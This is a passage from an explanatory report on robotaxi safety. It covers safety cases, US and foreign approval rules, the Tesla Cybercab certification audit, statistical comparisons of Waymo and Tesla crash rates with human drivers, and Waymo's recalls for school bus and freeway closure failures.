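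A real planner handles continuous positions and speeds, so engineers usually prove a property of a simplified model. They must then show that the actual code behaves like the model. This step is hardest for large learned networks, so engineers may instead prove that a separate checker, like the one *SanDRA* uses, is correct.

As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the proof depends on correct input. If the cameras miss the flashing lights, the planner may drive past the bus without breaking its rule.

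### Retesting after a change

A regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work. To catch regressions, engineers run each new release through a library of old situations and compare the results with the previous version's.

The library of simulated scenes has to be large enough to reveal a rare failure. If new software passes one school bus in 200 illegally, 200 simulated encounters have a 63% chance of revealing the failure, and about 600 have a 95% chance. A library with three school bus scenes would probably not reveal it.

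When engineers change the prediction software, they also have to rerun the whole chain, from sensor data to steering, even though the planner's own code hasn't changed. Testing the planner on stored predictions from earlier drives would save time, but those predictions come from the old version, so the test can't find a fault in the new one. Waymo has not published the tests it ran on the August 2025 release, so outsiders can't tell whether it lacked suitable scenes, reran too little of the software or missed a warning in the results.

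New hardware is harder to retest because old recordings no longer match what the car would receive from, for example, a new camera in a different position. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes that changing the sensors requires repeating full road tests of the complete system.

### The safety case

No single test method is enough, so makers combine the results of several in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard UL 4600 sets out what a safety case should cover. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works properly but can't see through glare.

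Under these standards, a maker sets an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk it will tolerate, and a validation target, which is the result that would show it has met the criterion. The maker can use the Poisson formula to derive the target from the criterion. If the criterion is at most one illegal pass per 100,000 school bus encounters, a suitable target would be 300,000 representative encounters without an illegal pass.

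Part of an invented case for school buses might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a bus with its signals on | Tests on 20,000 labelled images | Buses in the next city look similar |
| The planner waits until the signals are off | A formal check | The code matches the model |
| Remote assistants judge buses correctly | A test on 500 recorded scenes | They are as careful on a long shift |

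The argument could fail even if every claim is true. For instance, another feature might be able to cancel the wait, and no row covers that.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes Waymo's approach. The top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", since no car can be free of risk. Waymo groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. For driving behaviour, its criteria depend on factors such as how severe a collision could be and whether the car started the conflict or responded to it. Reviewers then check whether the evidence is credible, the argument is coherent and staff have carried out the process as written.

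The document describes methods, and Waymo has not published the safety case. BMW has also been selective about what it publishes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains how the company prepared its first Level 3 system for release, but warns that its example numbers are not fully realistic. Outsiders can judge from such papers whether a company asks sensible questions, but not how well it answers them.

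The main criticism of safety cases is that makers write and grade their own. A team that has spent years on a car and has a launch date will tend to look for evidence that the car is safe. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and reply that publishing the approach reduces the bias. Publishing it may help, but a company can follow a well-designed method and still leave out an unfavorable result.

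In November 2025 Waymo (2025) also announced that an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and watched remote assistants at work. They confirmed that Waymo's processes followed industry guidance, which does not establish that the cars were safe. Waymo was still sending the school bus repair to its fleet that month, and in January a remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer about a bus. These failures suggest that an audit of the process is weak evidence about any particular release, though they don't prove the audit wrong, because a sound process can still approve faulty software.

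The best argument for self-assessment is that only the developer knows the system well enough, and a regulator would need many specialists to check every release. An outside assessor could still usefully pick some claims at random, ask for the raw evidence and rerun the tests.

### Who has to approve the vehicle

Governments differ mainly in whether an official has to agree before the public rides:

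| Place | Who approves | What the decision is about |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nobody in advance. The maker certifies the vehicle | Equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission | Driverless operation and passenger service |
| United Kingdom | The government, under a 2024 law | Whether the vehicle drives safely enough |
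| European Union and other countries using UN rules | A national approval authority | Whether the type of vehicle is free of unreasonable risk |

In California, companies get approval for driverless service in stages. Waymo needed four approvals from the Public Utilities Commission between July 2019 and August 2023 to move from pilot rides with a safety driver to a regular driverless service (Waymo, 2024). Each stage gives officials some experience with the fleet before it grows, but they can still miss a rare fault. Cruise held driverless permits when its car dragged a woman in San Francisco.

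Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average driving, but the dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica crash shows that it is hard to turn into a test. As of 2025, the government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

The UN's Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Neither makes clear how to treat harms that don't show up in accident statistics, such as a blocked ambulance. UN member countries have negotiated a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case and an audit of the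 manufacturer's safety management.

### The Tesla Cybercab audit

The United States relies on manufacturers to certify their vehicles honestly and on NHTSA to check afterwards. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, and its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000.

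The brake standard shows the difficulty, because it requires brakes "activated by means of a foot control". Tesla may argue that such rules don't apply to a car without a driver. A week after opening the audit, NHTSA ordered the company to answer 21 requests under oath, including one for the standards it considers inapplicable. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that failing to answer fully and truthfully could cost Tesla up to $139 million. The agency also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car.

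Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond, received an extension to October 30, and replied. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the reply is a single sentence stating that the whole file is confidential. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox instead asked for an exemption from parts of eight standards for its own car. NHTSA (2026) invited public comment on the request in March and approved it in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). An exemption would have limited how many Cybercabs Tesla could make, as Axios explained in *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), but it would also have let the public comment first.

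Tesla's legal problem may be temporary. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* reported that in June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system can drive. These vehicles would still have to meet the same stopping distances. But NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them.

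Neither the audit nor the proposed change tests how the Cybercab drives. A car could meet every federal equipment standard and still run red lights, and NHTSA would learn this only from the car's record on the road.

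## Measuring safety once the fleet is on the road

Once a fleet is carrying passengers, researchers can divide its crashes by its miles and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. Both rates have to count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road. Waymo has published enough data for a careful comparison, but Tesla has not, and early press estimates for its robotaxis were misleading. Even a sound crash rate doesn't show whether a car keeps breaking a traffic rule without hitting anything.

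### Making the two rates comparable

Robotaxi companies report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. Until the federal order changed in 2025, they had to report a crash even if a robotaxi had only scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human crash rates come mostly from police records. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, estimates that drivers never report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes.

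One solution is to compare only crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records, such as those with an injury or an inflated airbag. Towing is a poor substitute because fleet operators tow a car that can't resume automated driving even if it has little damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was.

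Researchers can also correct for unreported crashes. If people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68.

Comparing a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers requires accounting for where each drives, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 4 appears to be 43% higher. But if the fleet does four-fifths of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of roads would average 5.2, so the fleet's rate is 23% lower than theirs.

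Crash rates can mislead when one counts crashes and another counts crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, involving 3.3 vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure.

Most comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers count every crash, regardless of who caused it. This is fair because human drivers also get hit by other people. Leaving out the crashes a driver didn't cause would be unfair if it were done only for robotaxis.

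### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. These are the rates per million miles:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
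| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from state police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, adjusts the human rates for where in each city its cars drive, and applies the 32% correction to injury crashes only. The correction is uncertain because it is a national estimate, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

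The serious injury result is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if chance is the only source of error. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get one.

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covered 7.1 million miles and found an injury crash rate 80% below that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended this to 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than for human drivers, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.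 The reduction has stayed close to 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

Waymo's current safety record is weakest on rear-end collisions. They account for 88 of its roughly 182 injury crashes, and Waymo had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would have had. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them.

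### Independent checks

In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger published IIHS's own comparison, *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Only 159 of the 736 crashes met or might have met that standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

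Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles. According to Collision Repair Mag, human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Drivers at the overall human rate would have had about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure means very little.

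The study also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, and were themselves rear-ended 40% less often. Robotaxis are commonly suspected of braking abruptly and causing other drivers to hit them. Abrupt braking may cause some crashes, but not enough for Waymo's cars to be rear-ended more often than human drivers are.

IIHS set its own standard for what counted as a crash, but it relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for a comparison like this. Teoh and colleagues warned that reading every report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

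### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often drive empty, so many of their crashes involve a vehicle with no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 44% of those with passengers aboard and 14% of those without.

If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, the number of injury crashes would rise by a little over half. Applying that increase to Waymo's latest rate would shrink its 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 72%. This is only a rough estimate, because Jang's data include other companies and end in 2024. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. This is convincing evidence of a benefit, but less convincing evidence of the exact size of the injury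 reduction.

Another objection is that the average driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo answers that its analysis measures the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are right. A car could comfortably beat the average and still fall short of the "careful and competent" driver standard in British law.

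The average human-driven car is also older and has fewer safety features. This difference is easier to adjust for with insurance claims than with police records. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. These were liability claims, which also partly reflect who was at fault.

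The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't allow it, even though crashes are more frequent late at night. It also covers little driving in snow, since none of the five cities gets much. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results also pool miles from many software versions, so a dangerous new release would barely change the overall results at first.

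Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. By the Poisson method, even 271 million miles without a death would not quite be enough to show that they are no worse.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It points out that its cars avoid drunk driving and speeding, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. This and the large drop in serious injuries make fewer deaths likely. But a rare software fault could kill people in ways that human drivers seldom do, and it might not show up in the injury figures first.

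### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

In early 2026, journalists tried a similar comparison for Tesla with far less data. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for ordinary driving was one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and a federal estimate was one crash per 500,000 miles. The robotaxis therefore appeared to crash four times as often as the Tesla figure and more than eight times as often as the federal one.

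Fourteen is a small count. If the true rate would produce 7.65 crashes on average over that distance, a fleet would still have a 2.5% chance of 14 or more. If the average were 23.5, it would have a 2.5% chance of 14 or fewer. These two values give the 95% range:

800,000 ÷ 23.5 ≈ 34,000 miles per crash

800,000 ÷ 7.65 ≈ 105,000 miles per crash

Even the better end of the range is far below 229,000 miles, so bad luck does not explain the gap. Much of the gap probably comes from what counted as a crash.

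Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reproduced the 17 crash descriptions that Tesla released in May 2026, which fall into four groups:

| What happened | Reports |
|---|---|
| Someone else hit the car while it was stationary | 6 |
| Another vehicle hit the car while it was moving at 2 or 6 mph | 2 |
| The car made contact with something while the software was driving | 7 |
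| A remote operator was driving | 2 |

In one of the stationary cases, a pedicab brushed the wing mirror of a car waiting at a red light. In another, a scooter rider bumped into the back of a stopped car and rode off along the sidewalk. Few people would report either event to the police.

IIHS found that about 22% of reported robotaxi crashes were serious enough for a police report. Applying that share to Tesla's 14 early crashes makes them roughly comparable with human ones and leaves about three, or one per 267,000 miles, with a 95% range from one per 91,000 to one per 1.3 million. The comparison with one crash per 500,000 miles was also flawed, because that figure is close to the national rate for crashes, not for crashed vehicles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crashed vehicle per 300,000 miles. On this evidence, Tesla's robotaxis could have crashed several times more or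 less often than human drivers.

The narratives don't rule out fault in Tesla's software either. The seven contacts involved a metal chain, a wooden pole, a parked tow truck, a trailer hitch, two kerbs and a dog. A safety monitor who could intervene was in the car each time, so the record reflects the software and the monitor together. The software alone might have done worse.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that the count has since risen to 43. Safety monitors were aboard in 19 of the crashes. The other 24 happened over nearly two million miles driven without monitors through September 2026, or about one per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range from 56,000 to 130,000. This range overlaps the earlier one, so it does not show that removing the monitors changed how often the cars crashed. Tesla's mileage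 with monitors aboard is missing, so nobody can calculate a rate for all 43 crashes.

Motorhead stresses that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the fleet was growing, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that raw counts like these reflect how much and where a system drives as well as how it behaves.

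The comparison is more favourable to Tesla when it covers only injuries. The newsletter mentions one injury crash among the 24. At the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about six over the same distance. This weakly suggests that Tesla's driverless cars may cause fewer injuries than human drivers, but it depends on a single crash, and Tesla's cars may drive on easier roads and at easier hours than the drivers in Waymo's figure.

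### Counting windows in Tesla's assisted-driving figures

Tesla makes much larger claims for its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its finance chief reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk showed a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes. In a June letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these figures (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

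One dispute is over how recently the system must have been on for a crash to count against it. Tesla counts a crash if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. The longer window includes cases where the system steers into a bad position, the driver takes over, and the car crashes ten seconds later.

The choice of window can change both sides of a comparison. In an invented example, cars drive 100 million miles with the system on and 100 million with it off:

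| When the system was last on | Crashes | Five-second window | Thirty-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| At impact or up to 5 seconds before | 20 | Assisted | Assisted |
| 5 to 30 seconds before | 10 | Manual | Assisted |
| Earlier or never | 50 | Manual | Manual |

With the five-second window, manual driving has 60 crashes and assisted driving has 20, so the system looks three times safer. With the thirty-second window, the totals are 50 and 30, so it looks 1.7 times safer. Nobody outside Tesla can work out how much the choice of window matters, because they don't know how many real crashes fall between the two limits.

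Tesla has described its five-second rule as conservative because it counts crashes against the system even when the driver had already switched it off. There is a good argument for a short window, since a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds, and a driver who has been in control for that long may well have caused the crash alone. NHTSA is looking for possible defects, so it can accept some irrelevant crashes in its data. For a safety claim, it would be fairest to publish results for both the five-second and 30-second windows.

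The senators' other objections may matter more. They wrote that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with crashes nationwide in which a vehicle was towed, many of them milder, and its newer cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. Tesla's count also relies on data sent by the car, so it can miss a crash that destroys the transmitter. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that connection problems and damage may affect what it records.

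Even a flawless figure would describe the system together with an attentive driver. It could not show how the software would perform alone.

### Violations that end without a crash

A crash rate, however carefully matched, would not have revealed the defect that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses in 2025.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in a month, meets 5,000 school buses that are loading children, and illegally passes 50 of them. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, the fault adds an average of 0.005 injury crashes a month. At Waymo's current rate, the fleet would have about seven injury crashes a month anyway, so no one could detect the fault from the crash count.

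Counting violations per mile helps only a little. The fleet has five per million miles, which sounds low, and the number would fall to almost zero in July because schools are closed. A better measure divides by the number of times the rule applied:

violations per encounter = illegal passes ÷ school buses met while loading

Here the answer is 1%. This measure also gives a quick warning. If the fleet normally illegally passes one bus in 1,000 and a new release raises this to one in 100, the expected count in a five-day school week rises from about one to about 12, which engineers could notice long before the first injury.

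Violations are hard to count. A program can check each drive against a formal version of the rule, like the one written earlier in temporal logic. But if the car failed to recognise the bus, its log may contain neither the encounter nor the violation, so software that missed every bus could get a perfect score. Cameras on the buses, or people reviewing a random sample of the car's own video, would catch some of the missed violations.

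Other measures need less work but are harder to interpret:

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Violations serious enough for police to act on | Depends on whether an officer or camera was there |
| Hard braking | Late recognition, or needless stops | A hard stop may also be the right response |
| Near misses | Conflicts that almost became crashes | Depends on where the threshold is set |

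A near miss is often defined by time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car is 10 metres from a cyclist and closing at 8 m/s, the time to collision is 1.25 seconds. That counts as a near miss with a threshold of 1.5 seconds but not with a threshold of one second, so two companies' totals are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

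Minor collisions are useful for measuring safety because they happen more often than severe ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators, too few to judge severe collisions but enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor ones. Some of the collisions it reported were simulated, which let outsiders see dangerous situations that had not ended in contact on the road.

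Engineers can also do harm by trying too hard to improve a measure. The easiest way to reduce hard braking is to make the car brake less readily, as Uber did before the crash in Tempe. Hard braking is therefore more useful for choosing which video to review than as a target.

Companies have much of this information but publish little of it. Waymo's public downloads include data on miles and crashes but not on violations or encounters. Police and courts keep records of citations, and California's new notices will add to them, but none of these records show how often a car obeyed the rule. NHTSA can demand more data during an investigation, as it did when it asked Waymo about school buses.

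The two senators want NHTSA to require regular reports of mileage, fleet size, traffic violations, unplanned stops, interference with emergency vehicles, and incidents involving school buses or pedestrians. NHTSA regards its order as an early warning of defects, not a way to rank companies. Its concern about the burden on industry is reasonable for near misses, which need an agreed definition and may number in the thousands. The concern is less convincing for school bus incidents, because the rule is clear and a company needs the count anyway to know whether a software update has worked.

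## Repairing a defect and checking that the repair holds

A robotaxi company can update the software in thousands of cars within days because it owns them all and can send the update remotely. Finding out whether an update has fixed a fault takes much longer. Waymo updated its fleet in November 2025 to keep cars from passing stopped school buses, and in June 2026 to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, but both kinds of incident happened again.

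### The steps of a software recall

| Step | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| Detection | Which events count as a warning |
| Internal review | How many events justify action |
| Interim limits | Whether the cars keep driving, and where |
| Fix | Whether to correct the software or just keep cars away from the problem |
| Validation | How much evidence is enough for a release |
| Staged release | How many cars get the new software first |
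| Filing | When a problem becomes a defect that the company must report |
| Regulator's check | Whether the incidents have stopped |

A company can repair a defect before or after reporting it to NHTSA. In December 2024, Waymo finished replacing the software behind its collisions with gates and chains, but it didn't file the recall report until May 2025. It finished the school bus update 23 days before filing that recall report. It reported the defect involving closed freeway lanes a few days before the update was ready.

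NHTSA does not approve a software repair in advance. When Waymo reported the first freeway recall, NHTSA acknowledged it by letter and asked the company to check that the details were correct. The agency generally doesn't examine whether a repair works unless there are signs that it has failed.

The first warning can come from inside or outside the company. Waymo's monitoring detected a school bus incident on September 22, 2025, but NHTSA opened its investigation that October in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most of the reports came from Austin because school buses there carry enforcement cameras. Reports from Atlanta depended on chance witnesses. A city without cameras or witnesses could have had as many violations with no record of them.

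In a staged release, a few cars receive the new software first. This is a good way to catch a common new fault, such as needless hard braking, but it provides little evidence that a rare existing fault has been fixed. Before the school bus update, Waymo's fleet was receiving about one citation every four days. If a tenth of the cars had run the new software for a week, they would have received an average of only 0.17 citations even if the update had not fixed the fault.

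### Closed ramps and gaps between cones

The freeway incidents of 2026 led to two recalls and a state ban:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | A Waymo car enters a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five more incidents in Phoenix. Waymo then restricts freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
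| June 8 | Its Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 16–29 | The cars receive new software |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| October 1–November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving until it had introduced "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of freeway closures. One such measure might be to mark planned closures on the map, so that the car avoids the ramp even if it can't recognise the sign.

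The seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into the closed lane beside them. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* included a couple's account that their Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police following.

Both of Waymo's explanations for the May incidents, failed recognition and too much priority on avoiding other hazards, are plausible. Cones on a fast road may stand 15 metres or more apart, leaving plenty of room for a car to drive between them. The software has to recognise the row as a boundary despite the gaps. Even if it does, it could still cross the row if it treated a slow vehicle ahead as the greater danger.

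### The first freeway recall

The first recall, 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles that used Waymo's fifth-generation system and could travel on freeways without a driver. Waymo's Field Safety Committee halted freeway driving on May 19. Its Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later.

The choice of date matters because a company has five days to report a defect from when it knew, or should have known, about it. A critic could argue that Waymo knew enough on May 19, when it judged the problem serious enough to take its cars off freeways. Waymo could reply that it did not yet know the cause. This delay put few people at risk because the freeway restriction was in place throughout.

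The June 17 version of the recall report in NHTSA's files describes the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures. According to the amended version from July 2, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, slows the car when it may be inside one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo improved how it identifies planned construction zones and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that enters one.

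Repairing both suspected causes makes sense when a company isn't sure which one caused the incidents. Slowing the car also limits the harm if it still fails to detect the cones. But if the incidents stop, nobody can tell which change stopped them. For example, better information about planned closures could keep most cars away from cones and hide a fault that remains in the software.

Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after the first cars received the update and four days before the last ones did. This could have been safe if Waymo sent only updated cars. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume" on June 25, so the later date may be when most passengers could take freeway trips again.

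Before the return, Waymo could test the repair only in simulation, on recorded drives or under supervision. It could replay the 13 incidents from April and May, but even if the new version handled all of them correctly, Waymo could be 95% confident only that the software fails in fewer than about 21% of similar situations. To bring that figure down to 1%, the software would have to handle about 300 varied closures without a mistake.

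### The second recall and California's freeway ban

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

Also on November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the second recall notice, cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures, which doesn't help when a car encounters one anyway.

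California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered active work zones. Incidents on May 18 had led to restrictions and corrective actions, but a department spokesperson told KQED that more incidents followed (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. Its cars had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

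The second recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. This is more than in June because it includes sixth-generation cars as well as fifth-generation ones. The recall describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which still doesn't specify how much of the fault lies in recognition and how much in the response.

As of November 30, the second recall had no final remedy, according to Rivers, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways instead. The restriction prevents the incidents while it lasts and gives the company time to find the cause, which a quick update made under pressure to resume service might not allow.

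Waymo judged its own repair in June, but under the state's order, the department now decides when the cars can return. Waymo must give the department evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The department has not published a numerical standard for this evidence, such as a maximum share of closures that the cars may enter by mistake.

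### When to stop driving

Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on April 11 and been ready to take its cars out of service, without waiting for five more incidents a week later. He counts the freeway repair as Waymo's third quick fix that led to further incidents and a recall, after its fixes for floods and school buses.

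Because the cars share software, one car's mistake is evidence about the others. A single incident can still be a fluke, and a company that stopped its fleet after every one would rarely drive. Restricting freeway driving is a precaution that causes fairly little disruption, since most passengers can still reach their destinations on slower roads.

A more limited rule would be to order other cars in the area off the freeway after the first incident of the day. Of the 24 incidents in the two freeway recalls, at least 18 happened on four days: five on April 19, seven on May 18, and three each on November 5 and 9. If Waymo had noticed the first incident on each of those days immediately and followed this rule, it could have prevented up to 14 incidents. The number would be lower if several cars entered the same closure within minutes of each other.

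Suspending service during the hours when school buses run would be more expensive, because buses use ordinary streets all over a city. Austin's school district asked Waymo to do this in late 2025, and Waymo refused. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law, and whether people outside the company should have a say.

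By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, a hypothetical fleet that drives 8,000 miles a day in one city while school buses are running would prevent roughly 0.5 injury crashes over 20 school days, if average human drivers would otherwise have driven those miles. If the fleet illegally passed six school buses in the same period, suspending service during those hours would prevent more injuries than it caused only if more than one pass in 12 hurt somebody. If hitting a child counts as ten times as bad as an average injury crash, the threshold falls to one pass in 120.

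Nobody was hurt in the school bus incidents that Koopman discusses, but there were far too few of them to show that the risk of injury per incident is below one in 120. It probably is, because human drivers pass school buses illegally far more often than they hit a child. On these numbers, Waymo had a reasonable case for refusing to suspend operations.

Waymo had a weaker case for continuing without further precautions. Koopman suggests that it could have kept the service running and either put safety drivers in the cars or used school bus tracking apps to route cars away from the buses. As far as he knew, Waymo did neither. A detour of a few minutes has almost no effect on the number of crashes prevented, so avoiding even a small risk to children would justify it.

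The calculation also treats the school bus law as one more risk to weigh, which courts don't allow human drivers to do. Someone who illegally passed dozens of school buses would probably lose their licence, however good the rest of their record. Koopman proposes something like a points system for automated vehicles, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating its vehicles or keep them out of certain places.

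The limit is hard to set because a fleet drives far more than one person. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drives 100 miles a day, the fleet drives as far in a day as a typical American does in about 35 years. A limit designed for one person would suspend even a very careful fleet within weeks. The points would have to depend on how often the cars encountered the situation, and companies don't publish that.

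### The school bus query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to examine whether an earlier recall has solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency opened the query because most of the school bus incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished its repair in November 2025. It will also investigate what caused those later incidents.

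Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

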